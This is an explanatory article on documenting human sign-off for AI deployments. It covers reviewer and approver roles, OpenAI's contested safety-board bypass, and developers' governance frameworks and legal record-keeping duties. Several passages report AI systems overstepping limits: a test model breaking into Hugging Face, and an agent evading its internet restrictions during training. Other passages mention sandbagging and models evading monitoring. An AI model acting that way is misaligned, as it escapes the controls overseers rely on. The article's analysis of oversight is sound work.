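# Recording human approvals of AI deployment decisions: reviewer roles, conflicts of interest and fatigue

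## What an approval is and why it needs a record

Before an organisation puts an artificial intelligence (AI) model into use, one or more people usually have to agree to it. This may be the chief executive or a safety committee at a company that develops models, or the head of a department at a hospital or bank that buys a system. An *approval*, or sign-off, is the recorded consent of a named person or body to a specific deployment, with any conditions on it. The *approval record* is the stored account of what the organisation decided, who took part and in what role, what evidence they relied on, and who disagreed.

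Most of these decisions happen inside companies, and outsiders learn little about them. A lawsuit against OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, is a partial exception. In 2026, former executives and directors of the company testified about how some of its releases had come about, including a disagreement over who had allowed what.

### The dispute over OpenAI's deployment safety board

OpenAI had an internal deployment safety board to review new models before release. The board came up in *Musk v. Altman*, which Elon Musk filed in federal court in August 2024, according to the Daily Journal. Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, accused the company, its chief executive Sam Altman and its president Greg Brockman of abandoning a charitable mission to enrich insiders. Safety review was relevant to that claim as a sign of whether OpenAI still took its mission seriously. On 7 May 2026, a former safety employee,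 a director who had voted to remove Altman and an expert on nonprofit governance each suggested that the company was not properly fulfilling its mission (The Mendocino Voice, 2026).

The day before, the jury had watched a video deposition of Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer. According to Futurism's *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI's Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*, she testified that Altman had incorrectly told her the legal department had cleared a new model to skip the safety board. When a lawyer asked whether she believed Altman was telling the truth, she said no. Ratnam (2026), in *Sam Altman vs Elon Musk*, adds that Murati checked with Jason Kwon, then OpenAI's general counsel, and that his version did not match Altman's. Both articles are second-hand, so their gist is more reliable than their exact wording. Her account fits the rest of her testimony,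 in which she complained that Altman would tell one person one thing and the next person the opposite, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026).

Other testimony at the trial concerned a release of GPT-4, OpenAI's main language model of 2023, in India without the safety board's approval. Khaleej Times reports that Shivon Zilis, a former member of the board of directors (a different body from the safety board), said the directors had voiced "extreme concern" that the company was releasing ChatGPT without any communication to them.

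These witnesses have interests of their own. Zilis works for Neuralink, one of Musk's companies, and has four children with him. Murati runs a competing AI company. But she wanted Altman to stay as chief executive in 2023, and in Financial Express' *‘My concern with Sam was…’* she attributes her differences with him to management, so she does not seem to be trying to prove that he endangered the public.

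Altman took the stand on 12 May. When Musk's lawyer asked whether he had misled people in business, he answered "I do not think so" (Hairsine, 2026, *OpenAI boss Sam Altman says Musk wanted control of company*). In Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026), he acknowledges having heard people call him deceptive and says he believes he is trustworthy. OpenAI responded to the suit by saying that Musk wanted to damage a competitor of his company xAI. None of these replies to the general charge addresses the safety board.

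The verdict did not address Murati's account either. On 18 May an advisory jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge accepted the finding, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The jury did not rule on the merits, as Fortune (2026) noted, and Musk said on social media that he would appeal, PBS reported. Even a ruling on the merits might not have resolved the matter, because the dismissed claims were for breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, not for skipping a review. The public therefore has one executive's sworn recollection of a conversation and another's general denial, with no finding about which is right.

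### The roles, on one example

A *deployment decision* is a decision to put an AI model or system into use, inside or outside the organisation, or to widen that use. Suppose a hospital has bought an AI system that drafts replies to patients' messages and wants to try it in one clinic. Deciding whether to start the trial is a deployment decision. If the hospital later extends the system to a second clinic, or from questions about appointments to questions about medicines, it makes a new deployment decision each time, even though the software has not changed.

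A patient-safety specialist tests the drafts and recommends starting with appointments only. She is a *reviewer*, someone who examines the evidence and gives a recommendation but may not have the power to decide. The medical director is the *approver*, the person or body with authority to say yes or no. He gives a *release approval* when he consents to the system as a whole before it goes into use. After that, a nurse reads each draft and presses a button to send it. Each press is a *run-time approval*, which covers one action or output of a system already in use. The director may give two release approvals in a year, while the nurse may give a hundred run-time approvals in a day. A committee of the hospital's board can call for the papers and overrule the director. It is an *oversight body*, meaning a board, committee or trust that can examine the approver's decision and, in some organisations,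 reverse it.

Conflicts of interest and fatigue can undermine an approval even when all the roles are clear. A *conflict of interest* is a personal, financial or organisational interest that could bias a reviewer's or approver's judgement, whether or not it does. The medical director would have one if he owned shares in the software's vendor. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* reports a real example from the OpenAI trial, where Musk's lawyers drew attention to OpenAI's dealings with companies in which Altman holds a stake, including the chip maker Cerebras and the fusion company Helion. Altman's stake in Cerebras is enough to create a conflict of interest in a decision about a contract with the company, but it isn't evidence that he decided anything differently because of it. *Fatigue* is the loss of attention or effort through sustained work, and it is a much greater risk for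 the nurse late in her shift than for the director.

The safety board's role in the OpenAI story is ambiguous. Futurism describes its job as reviewing models, whereas the testimony about India refers to its approval. If the board was only a reviewer, a release that bypassed it missed some advice. If it was the approver, the release had no valid consent unless someone else had the power to grant an exemption. (The testimony concerns OpenAI in Murati's time, not its present decision chain.) People inside a company can work for years without settling whether a committee reviews or approves, and may find out only when someone wants to skip it.

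### What a record is for

A record's most basic use is to show that a review took place. An auditor at the hospital should be able to learn, without interviewing anyone, which version of the system the specialist tested and when. At OpenAI, a dated entry for the model Murati had in mind would show whether the safety board eventually reviewed it, and an entry for GPT-4 in India would show whether the board reviewed that release before the launch, after it, or never.

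Authority is harder, and it is the centre of Murati's complaint. Murati says Altman told her the legal department had found that the safety board need not see the model. Several things could explain why Kwon's version differed. Altman may have misstated the department's view, misunderstood one of its lawyers, or spoken to a lawyer other than Kwon, or the department may have changed its mind between the two conversations. Murati plainly did not accept the more charitable explanations, but she could test them only by asking Kwon, and outsiders cannot test them at all. A two-line record would have been enough to tell these cases apart if it gave the model and version, the rule that put it outside the board's remit, the lawyer who had reached that conclusion, and the date.

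It matters who writes those two lines, because an entry about someone's authority is useful when it comes from that person, here the lawyer. If Murati or a product manager had written "cleared by legal" on Altman's word, the disputed claim would have appeared in the file as fact.

The release in India raises a similar problem. When a launch lacks the board's approval, nobody may have authorised it, an executive may have properly authorised it by another route, or people may have been honestly confused about whether the rule covered a launch in a single country. Each case calls for a different remedy, and it is difficult to choose between them without a record of who consented and under what power.

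A record also lets people who were not in the room reconstruct the reasons for an approval. Memory is a poor substitute, as the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript* illustrates. Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist and a director, had written a memo about Altman before the board removed Altman in November 2023. He testified that either one or all three of the independent directors had asked him to collect supporting screenshots, but he no longer remembered which, or exactly what had led to the memo. The memo was about Altman rather than any one release, but it shows directors using screenshots of old messages to piece together how their own company's management had behaved.

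The removal went badly for a similar reason. The board's public explanation was that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" (quoted in Futurism). Murati, the newly appointed interim chief executive, pressed the directors for a fuller justification, Khaleej Times reports, and in her deposition she criticized how they had handled the removal. Employees protested, and Altman was back within five days. The directors may have had sound reasons for their decision and legal grounds for saying so little about it. But an oversight body that reverses or punishes a decision needs a record of its reasons as much as the approver does, because it too will have to persuade people who did not hear the discussion.

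Conditions depend on a record more than any other part of an approval, because someone has to act on them after everyone's attention has moved elsewhere. The hospital's director might allow appointment questions only and ask for a new review after sixty days. If these conditions exist only in meeting minutes or in his head, a clinic manager who switches on medicine questions in the third month breaks the first one without knowing it. The OpenAI dispute offers no clear case of this kind, but it could have. If the lawyers had exempted the model because only a few customers would get it, a wider launch would have ended the exemption, and the product team could have known this only from a written condition.

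Records also help a company learn from errors, which is probably their most valuable use over time, but this takes a complete set because a single record is of little use. The incidents involving Murati's model, the release in India and the ChatGPT launch came out in a lawsuit against OpenAI, where nobody had a reason to bring up releases that were reviewed normally. Although the three look like a pattern together, one cannot infer from them how often review at OpenAI failed. Somebody with the full records could count the exemptions, see who asked for them and why, and check whether exempted releases later had more trouble than reviewed ones.

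### What a record cannot show

A record cannot show by itself that anyone thought about the evidence. If the hospital's director spends an afternoon with the test report, queries two results and then signs, the file holds his name, the date, the version number and a link to the report. It holds the same information if he signs between two meetings without opening the report. Asking him to tick a box that he has read it does not help, because he could tick the box without reading it. Finding out whether the review was real requires evidence from outside the approval, such as how long the reviewers spent or whether they catch faults planted to test them.

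A second limit is that approval records omit decisions that were never submitted for approval. If the people who launched GPT-4 in India did not submit the launch to the board, the board's records would not mention it, however well kept they were, and a reader would see nothing wrong. Finding the gap requires comparing the records with a list of every model in use and where it is used. Without such a list, an organisation's audit covers only the releases that were submitted, which were already the most likely to be in order.

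### Defensive writing and legal exposure

A serious objection to keeping detailed records, usually raised by lawyers, is that an opponent may use anything a reviewer writes against the company in court. Suppose an engineer notes that she has little confidence in one of the safety tests, and the company releases the model anyway. If something goes wrong, a plaintiff can cite her note as evidence. Reviewers who foresee this write defensively. Some hedge every statement to avoid blame, and others leave their doubts out of the record and mention them only in conversation. The company is then still exposed to legal claims and has a worse record of its decisions.

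The Musk trial gives the objection some support. During Altman's brief removal in 2023, he texted Murati to ask whether things were going well or badly, and she replied, "Sam this is very bad". Fortune (2026) reported that the exchange became evidence in the case and then the source of many internet memes. People who have seen this happen to a colleague will be careful about what they write.

But it was a text message. An organisation that gives up formal records still produces messages and emails, and its staff still remember what happened. A court can demand all of this evidence, and the organisation won't have the one document that would put the messages in context. Sometimes the person with the most to lose from a missing record is the one who followed the procedure. If Altman's account of the legal department's view was right, a dated note from one of its lawyers would have spared him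 a damaging piece of testimony.

The reply does not fully solve the problem, and some doubts will stay unwritten whatever the policy is. An organisation can reduce the damage by asking reviewers for short entries, written at the time, that cover only what they tested, found and recommended and don't speculate about blame. Legal advice needs separate handling. The approval record can give the outcome and the lawyer's name while the reasoning stays in a confidential memo. In some jurisdictions even the outcome may count as confidential advice, so the legal department should settle the wording before the first contested release. If managers want reviewers to write down their doubts, they have to accept that some releases will go ahead over a doubt that later proves right, and that the record will name both the doubter and the approver.

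## Assigning who reviews, who decides and who can reverse

A record can name who raised doubts and who approved only if the organisation has already decided who does which job. The four jobs in a release decision are preparing the evidence, challenging it, making the decision, and overseeing that decision. At the hospital in the earlier example, the patient-safety specialist tested the drafts and also recommended how to start the trial, so nobody questioned her tests before they reached the medical director. That is probably good enough for a trial limited to appointments. Once the system answers questions about medicines, a gap in her tests could hurt a patient, and the hospital would want a second person, perhaps a pharmacist, to check them for gaps.

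| Role | What the holder must know | What power the holder needs | What the signature means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparing the evidence | How the tests work, which version they covered and what they leave out | Access to the system and to all test runs, including failed ones | These are the results, with every limit I know of |
| Challenging it (the reviewer) | Enough about the subject to think of tests the preparer did not run | The raw results, the right to ask for more tests, and a direct line to the approver | I looked for faults in this evidence, and these are the ones I found |
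| Deciding (the approver) | The remaining risk, the benefit, and the alternatives, such as a smaller release | Authority to refuse, delay or attach conditions, and money for safeguards | I accept the remaining risk on the organisation's behalf |
| Overseeing (the oversight body) | What the approver decided and where the reviewers disagreed | Access to the papers without the approver's permission, and ideally the power to reverse | I examined how this decision came about |

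Reviewers can sign a release form without supporting the release. A tester who signs an accurate report of alarming results has done her job, and she may well oppose the launch. If the form has a single column headed "approved by", anyone who sees her name there a year later will assume she agreed to the launch.

Small organisations rarely have four people to spare. With two, it is safer for one to prepare the evidence and the other to challenge it and decide. The worst arrangement is for one person to both prepare the evidence and decide on it, because then nobody else checks the tests for mistakes. When an organisation buys its AI system, the vendor has usually prepared much of the evidence, so the buyer's own specialist acts as a challenger and needs the vendor's raw results more than its summary.

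The job of challenging a report is easy to leave out, because a report that nobody has challenged looks the same as one that survived a challenge. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, calls for structured safety documentation before a developer continues any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). The ideal is a *safety case*, an evidence-based argument about risk like those engineers write for aircraft and nuclear plants. Whoever writes such an argument has a conclusion to defend, so someone else has to look for anything that would defeat it.

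OpenAI has brought in outsiders for part of that work. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the company signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, giving them access to internal material such as source code, training data and unfinished models. Transluce is the clearest challenger, since its job is to examine OpenAI's own alignment tests and find what they miss. Apollo will study whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether existing safeguards would catch them. Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers, so it is closer to preparing evidence. ITPro mentions access and published reports, but no power to hold up a release.

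### OpenAI's chain, step by step

Appendix B of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) gives a detailed public example of a decision chain. The framework covers only severe harm, meaning the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It tracks three areas where a model's abilities could lead to such harm: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself.

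The first step is to decide whether a release falls under the framework, which it does if it has a plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold that existing safeguards do not address. This includes every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release, some agents that only employees use, and significant changes to an existing model's conditions of use, such as publishing its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). In unclear cases, an internal group of leaders called the Safety Advisory Group makes the final decision. Murati's testimony concerned a similar question, whether a new model could skip review. The April 2025 version of the framework came out after she left OpenAI, but under it a lawyer's opinion would not settle that question.

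OpenAI staff then run automated tests and put the results into a Capabilities Report. The advisory group reads the report and either determines whether the model has crossed a threshold or asks for a deeper study, which might involve outside experts or laboratory work. A model crosses the lower threshold, High, if it significantly increases the risk of severe harm through an existing route, and OpenAI must then have safeguards in place before release. It crosses the higher threshold, Critical, if it opens a new route to severe harm, and OpenAI then requires safeguards during development as well.

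A model over a threshold has a second document, the Safeguards Report. It lists the ways severe harm could occur, the safeguards against each, how well they work and how much risk is left. The advisory group can recommend deployment, ask for more tests of the safeguards, or find them inadequate and propose different conditions.

"OpenAI Leadership", meaning the chief executive or someone they designate, makes the go/no-go decision and accepts any remaining risk. It can decide without the advisory group's participation because, as OpenAI puts it, the group cannot "filibuster". Leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms, which it may renew. It also appoints the chair, who makes any final decision the group needs.

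The last step is the board of directors. Its Safety and Security Committee can observe the process, review decisions, and require reports and information from leadership. Under Appendix B, the power to reverse a decision or order a different course belongs to the board. A committee member who thinks a release was a mistake would therefore have to take the matter to the other directors.

The advisory group reviews releases, but it has final approval on some other questions, including scope and the *threat models*, which are written accounts of how a given ability could lead to severe harm. These choices come early and are easy to overlook, but they determine what the tests look for. If the group approves a threat model that omits a route to harm, a later Capabilities Report can be accurate and still not cover that route.

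The weakest part of the chain is timing. Appendix B does not require anyone to tell the committee before a launch, or to report that leadership went ahead without the advisory group. Reversing a decision a week after a chatbot launches still does some good because the company can switch the service off, but it cannot recall published weights. An organisation that copies this chain should notify its oversight body before any release that cannot be undone, and whenever the approver acts without the reviewers.

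### Changes to the chain since April 2025

In May 2026, OpenAI added a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet Californian and European rules. It refers readers back to Appendix B for deployment decisions, so the decision chain did not change. But it gives the board of OpenAI Ireland Limited, the company that provides the models in the European Union, oversight of the most serious risks there. OpenAI does not explain in the document whether the Irish directors could stop a European launch that leadership in the United States had approved. A deployer with subsidiaries in several countries should settle that question before a disagreement arises.

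In *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, Constantin (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was making a larger revision to its Preparedness Framework, which it considered a poor fit for the systems it was now building. Two events prompted the rewrite: an unreleased model being tested had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and OpenAI had found that its next model, Astra, might have reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still classified Astra under the existing framework.

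The latest account of the chain is OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026 and summarised in a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). OpenAI now divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. Before a model moves to the next stage, it and its safeguards must pass a safety review. The advisory group may check the decisions at each stage, and the Safety and Security Committee, which now belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, oversees them. In the 2025 text, the group reviewed every deployment in scope. The "may" could mean that some decisions now go through without the group's review, or it could be loose wording in the news summary.

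The three stages include an approval that many organisations would miss, when OpenAI's employees start using a new model in their daily work. The model then gains access to the internet and to the company's Slack messages, source code and infrastructure. OpenAI calls this a large change in risk, according to 日本時事新聞. A single approval before the public launch would come too late, because employees use the model before any customer sees it.

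### The dispute over who prepares OpenAI's evidence

In the first version of the framework, OpenAI assigned a Preparedness team to do the research and tests, monitor and forecast risks, and write regular reports to the Safety Advisory Group. The 2025 version describes the two reports in more detail but does not name the team that writes them.

That omission became more important in August 2026, when the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) repeats the claim and quotes a company spokesperson's denial, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." The spokesperson added that the research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement all report to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The Financial Times did not withdraw its report.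 Both sides seem to agree that senior staff inside existing teams are responsible for the separate subjects, but they disagree about whether this means the team still exists.

Who signs the reports matters more to an approver than the name. There is a reasonable case for the new arrangement, which The Next Web also makes. Colleagues can file warnings with a central safety team and then forget them. Specialists who work beside the engineers know more about the systems they test, so the evidence may well be better prepared.

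The three subjects are connected. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI warns that a model with strong hacking skills and enough autonomy could get around the company's monitoring, which would undermine its ability to track every other risk. It also lists *sandbagging*, in which a model does worse on a safety test than it would in real use. If the cybersecurity lead finds signs of either, the biology lead's reassuring results become less reliable. Somebody has to connect the two sets of findings. Jain is the obvious candidate, but the spokesperson did not say whether she signs a combined report.

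The reorganisation also makes a separate challenger more valuable. People on the team that builds a system come to know it well but become less detached, and reviewers from outside the team can restore some of that detachment. It is not publicly known whether the advisory group does this in practice. The Next Web points out that OpenAI has not said who decided to slow down Astra in August. Under Appendix B, it would have been the chief executive or a designee.

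### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Most developers' safety policies have an arrangement like this. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists accountability, through internal and external oversight, as a shared feature, though METR adds that each policy is unique.

Anthropic has two approvers where OpenAI has one. Under its Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, must both approve. They inform the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that elects some of the directors. The board and the Trust must both also approve when the case for going ahead rests heavily on *marginal risk*, the risk that a model adds to what other developers' models already pose.

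The exception makes sense because every developer can make the same argument. If each company reasons that its model is hardly more dangerous than its competitors', all of them can loosen their safeguards in turn while none appears to add much risk. People under commercial pressure will find this argument attractive, which is a good reason to let others decide. The word "heavily" is the weak point, because if the two approvers themselves judge how far their case depends on marginal risk, they also control whether the board and the Trust get a vote.

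OpenAI handles the same argument differently. It may lower its safeguards if it can rigorously confirm that another developer has released a comparably dangerous system without comparable protection. It must then find that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, publicly acknowledge the change, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the competitor's. These conditions limit what OpenAI can decide but do not add an approver, so the same leadership that wants the release can find that they are met.

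Anthropic revises its policy often, with version 3.0 in February 2026, 3.1 and 3.2 in April, and 3.3 in May (Anthropic, 2026). Version 3.2 changed the oversight role most. It lets the Trust request an outside review of Anthropic's Risk Reports, which assess the risk across all its deployed models. It also gives the Trust a say in who does the review and requires regular briefings for the Trust. A body needs information that the approver did not select before it can usefully disagree with the approver, and an outside review is one way to get it.

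The choice of approver matters most when the evidence is thin. In February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, but admitted that ruling this out was becoming harder and took more subjective judgement than it would like. It also published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model. According to its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as over the threshold when it could not rule that out. This approach gives the approver less discretion because doubt leads to stricter safeguards by default.

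Google DeepMind, Google's AI research division, relies on committees. Under the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, which Google has since revised, a model that reaches one of the company's critical capability levels can go into general use only after an appropriate governance body finds the safety case adequate. OpenAI's arrangement does not require a committee's consent for release. Google names several internal councils that may approve its response when a model comes close to a critical capability level, but it does not assign each kind of decision to a particular council, so an outsider could not tell from the policy which one had approved a given model.

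### Advice or veto

OpenAI's clause about filibusters covers two situations that should be treated separately. Leadership may release a model after the advisory group has examined it and recommended against release, or it may release one the group has not examined at all. A chief executive can defend the first decision as a difference of judgement, since he has heard the objection and accepts responsibility for overruling it. The second is much harder to defend because he does not know what the group would have objected to.

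The stated worry is that reviewers could block a launch by never finishing. A deadline solves that without letting anyone skip the review. The hospital could give its pharmacist ten working days to examine the medicine questions. If she has not answered by then, the medical director may decide without her, and the record shows that he did. If she answers in time, he must read her answer before deciding.

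There is a good case for letting reviewers advise but not veto. Someone has to weigh a release's risks against its benefits, and a reviewer whose whole job is to find risks is badly placed to do it. She will be blamed if she lets a harmful release through but not if she stops a useful one, so with a veto she would probably stop too many. Vetoes also let approvers avoid responsibility, since an executive can sign anything and say that the safety team would have objected if there had been a problem.

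However, advice helps only when the approver acts on it, and at OpenAI the approver also picks the advisers. Suppose a reviewer finds 70% of serious flaws and the approver finds none himself. If the approver acts on nine out of ten warnings, 37% of the flaws get through. If he acts on only half, 65% get through. If the reviewer had a veto, 30% would get through, but the reviewer would also block some good releases by mistake.

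An intermediate rule seems better than either for most organisations. The reviewer cannot stop a release for good, but her written objection moves the decision up one level. At the hospital, if the pharmacist objected, the medicine questions would go to the board's committee, and the director could not start until the committee had answered. Anthropic's rule on marginal risk is similar, but it is triggered by the type of argument rather than by somebody's objection. This kind of trigger is useful where staff may hesitate to contradict their superiors.

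A plain veto is still right for a few well-defined dangers. If a security chief finds that outsiders can download a model's weights, she should be able to block the launch until engineers fix the flaw. That decision involves few trade-offs, and a rule allowing her to make it will rarely do much harm.

### One approver, two or a committee

A single approver is easy to hold responsible, and everybody knows whom to ask. But one person has blind spots, and the natural remedy is to add a second approver. How much that helps depends on whether the two make the same mistakes, which few approval forms mention.

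Suppose, for illustration, that each of two approvers misses 30% of serious flaws and that either can stop a release. Out of 100 flaws, the first approver misses 30. If the second approver's mistakes are independent of the first's, the second misses 9 of those 30, and those 9 get through. If both rely on the same summary and miss exactly the flaws it omits, all 30 get through, and the second approval delays the release without catching any more flaws.

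Real cases fall somewhere between. For two approvers with the same miss rate *p*, the share of flaws that both miss is

p² + r × p(1 − p)

where *r* is the correlation between their misses, from 0 for independent errors to 1 for identical ones. With p = 0.3 and r = 0.5, the result is 19.5%, so even a moderate correlation loses about half the benefit of the second approver.

Two approvers' errors can be correlated because both read the same summary. Suppose the summary omits 20 of the 100 flaws, so neither approver can find them. Of the other 80, each misses 10, for a total of 30 each, and these misses are independent. Both then miss the same 1.25 of the 80 on average, so a little over 21 flaws get through, including the 20 that the summary omitted. A third approver who reads the same summary reduces the total only to about 20. If all three approvers' errors were wholly independent, the third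 would reduce it from 9 to fewer than 3.

It is therefore more useful to improve the evidence each approver sees. If one of the two works from the raw results, or has her own specialist do so, they are less likely to make the same mistakes. Anthropic's two approvers can share mistakes if both depend on one report, and so can members of a council who all read the same papers the evening before a meeting. The Hugging Face incident shows how an early error can affect later reviews. According to an account by OpenAI's chief scientist that Constantin cites, monitoring was not running on the model that escaped because the company had underestimated what the model could do. Any later reviewer who accepted that estimate would have repeated the mistake, however careful he was otherwise.

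Two other effects can cancel the gain. Approvers who know that a colleague will also check may check less carefully. If this raises each one's miss rate from 30% to 50%, a quarter of the flaws get through even when their errors are independent, only slightly fewer than the 30% that one careful approver would miss alone. The rule for combining the signatures matters even more. If a product team can launch when either approver agrees, a flaw gets through whenever at least one of them misses it, which happens 51% of the time at the original 30% miss rate. An organisation can end up with this rule by accident if staff who expect one executive to refuse can ask another instead.

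Extra approvers also block more good releases. If two approvers each wrongly refuse 10% of sound releases, independently of each other, together they block 19%. That may be acceptable when a hospital first uses its drafting system for questions about medicines, but it is too many when the hospital is only adding another question about opening hours.

A committee brings several kinds of expertise, and discussion can reveal a flaw that no single member would have noticed, but a committee can also leave nobody responsible. OpenAI's advisory group partly avoids this by letting its chair make the final decision when the group needs one. A sensible default for most organisations is to have a committee challenge the evidence and one named approver decide. A second required signature is worth adding only for releases that could cause serious or irreversible harm, and only if the second person can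 get the evidence independently of the first.

### Fast approval and delay

Under Appendix B of OpenAI's framework, the company can ask the advisory group to handle a report urgently when a risk of severe harm develops quickly, for example because staff have learned something alarming about a model. The group's chair then works with leadership on an immediate response. The provision does not offer the fast track for launches that managers under pressure tend to request.

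Other organisations could copy that asymmetry. One person should be able to stop a system and explain afterwards, because stopping is usually easy to undo. Everyone in the approval chain should have to agree before a system starts, since that can be hard to undo. At the hospital, any nurse who sees the system recommend a wrong dose should be able to have it switched off, but switching it on again should require the medical director's approval.

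The people who monitor an AI system need the authority to stop it. On 20 September 2026, one of OpenAI's agents got around the limits on its internet access during training and sent questions to an outside chatbot. According to the company's timeline, reported by 日本時事新聞, the monitoring system detected the behaviour within 15 minutes, a person began investigating three minutes later, and OpenAI stopped the work after two and a half hours. OpenAI has since described a central control that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction. The report does not explain why stopping the work took so long, and some of that time may have gone to necessary investigation. But if OpenAI spent much of it finding someone with the authority to stop the run, a faster control would not have helped.

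Delay also has drawbacks. After that incident, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October. Constantin reported that the monitoring OpenAI introduced in August adds roughly 20% to the computing power required. Companies facing such burdens will look for ways to speed up ordinary releases, and they can do so without skipping the review. Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI can reuse safeguards it has already tested for an earlier release, and smaller models derived from one that stayed below the High threshold ordinarily need no additional safety measures. Before a company relies on earlier evidence, someone other than the manager waiting to launch should check that the new release really resembles the old one.

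Delaying an approval can be dangerous. If the hospital's vendor has repaired the fault that led to a wrong dose, waiting a month for the next committee meeting would leave the faulty version in use. The director should switch off the medicine questions the same day and give the pharmacist a short deadline to test the repair. The director can then approve it for one clinic, with a full review to follow.

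## Writing the approval record

When the medical director approves a repaired system for one clinic, with a full review to follow, other people must be able to find those terms. The law sets a minimum for what the largest AI developers must document. Organisations that buy AI systems have other duties, mostly about how staff use a system after its release. A developer or a hospital can meet all these duties and still have no document naming the person who approved a release.

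### What developers must document

The safety chapter of Europe's code of practice for general-purpose AI, the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), sets the most detailed requirements. It covers *systemic risks*, the large-scale harms that the most capable models could cause. A developer that signs it must give the European Union's AI Office a Model Report by the time it puts such a model on the market. Under Measure 7.2, the report must justify in detail why the risks are acceptable and list the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. It must also describe how the developer made the decision, including whether outsiders' views informed it.

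If the AI Office considers a developer to be acting in good faith, the full report can arrive up to 15 business days late, but the reasons for proceeding must arrive without delay. This is sensible because a company that writes down its reasons long after a launch may be tempted to invent better ones than it had at the time, while descriptions of tests can wait a few days.

The Code requires a developer to keep its descriptions of the model, the evaluations and the safety measures for at least ten years after the model goes on the market, and its documents on serious incidents for at least five. The developer must also keep track of the "key decisions" in its risk management, but the Code sets no retention period for this information and lets the developer wait to compile it until the AI Office asks. Someone who compiles it three years later will have to rely on old emails and will already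 know how the release turned out. It is safer to write the approval record on the day of the decision and keep it as long as the tests it relies on.

Measure 7.2 does not require the approver's name, but other parts of the Code depend on someone giving approval. A Model Report counts as "confirmed" once it has the approvals required by the company's procedures, and the company must give the AI Office access to an updated report within five business days of confirmation. A company that does not record when its approver signed cannot show that it met the deadline.

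California's Senate Bill 53 focuses on what companies publish. Its main duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, according to the text in AGORA's database of AI laws (*California SB 53*, 2025). Each must publish a framework describing how it reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when deciding to deploy a model or use one extensively inside the company. By the time it releases a model, it must also publish a transparency report that gives the release date, intended uses and restrictions, and summarises the assessments of catastrophic risk and the role of outside evaluators.

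If a developer redacts one of these documents, it must keep the unredacted information for five years. The legislature did not specify when the five years begin. The rule does not cover an internal approval record that was never part of a published document.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has almost the same wording, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) confirms the five-year rule. The governor signed the original act in December 2025 and an amendment on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment replaced the earlier text entirely, so older summaries may describe duties that no longer exist. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Large developers will have to file a statement that names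 three contacts for official inquiries and, if the company is privately held, everyone who owns 5% or more of it, but they will not have to name anyone who approved a release.

Both states require large developers to comply with their own frameworks, and New York can fine those that don't up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A promise in a framework can therefore create a duty that isn't in the statute. OpenAI uses its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet California's requirement. In it, the company says it documents why a model's risks are acceptable and when that justification might fail, drawing on the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations when available. OpenAI therefore seems bound to keep a written justification for every release the framework covers. It makes no similar promise to record who accepted the risk or whether the advisory group agreed.

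### Logs and human oversight under the AI Act

The European Union's AI Act has separate rules for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, education and credit. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that people can notice new risks and monitor the systems in use. If the hospital's drafting system counted as high-risk, its log might show that it produced a draft at 15:02 on a Tuesday, but it would not show why the medical director let the clinic use the system.

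For certain high-risk systems that search a reference database for a match, Article 12 does require the log to identify the people who verified the result under Article 14, which deals with human oversight. These people give run-time approvals, and Article 12 does not require the log to identify who approved the system's release.

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires organisations that use high-risk systems to arrange competent human oversight and keep the logs for at least six months. Six months is too short for many purposes. If a patient complains eight months after receiving bad advice, the hospital may have deleted the log even though the release approval is still in force. The hospital would do better to keep logs for as long as the approval lasts, plus the time in which patients can still complain.

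Organisations also need evidence that the oversight exists. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* warns that teams often point to an organisational chart, which proves little. Better evidence would name the reviewer and state their authority, what triggers an intervention, and how to escalate a problem.

These duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that came into force a few days earlier postponed them. Stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and law enforcement now have until 2 December 2027, the National Law Review reports. Systems embedded in products already covered by EU safety rules have until 2 August 2028, according to Garrigues' *AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published*. Medical devices are among those products, so a European hospital needs to know whether its software is part of one.

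### The system and the evidence

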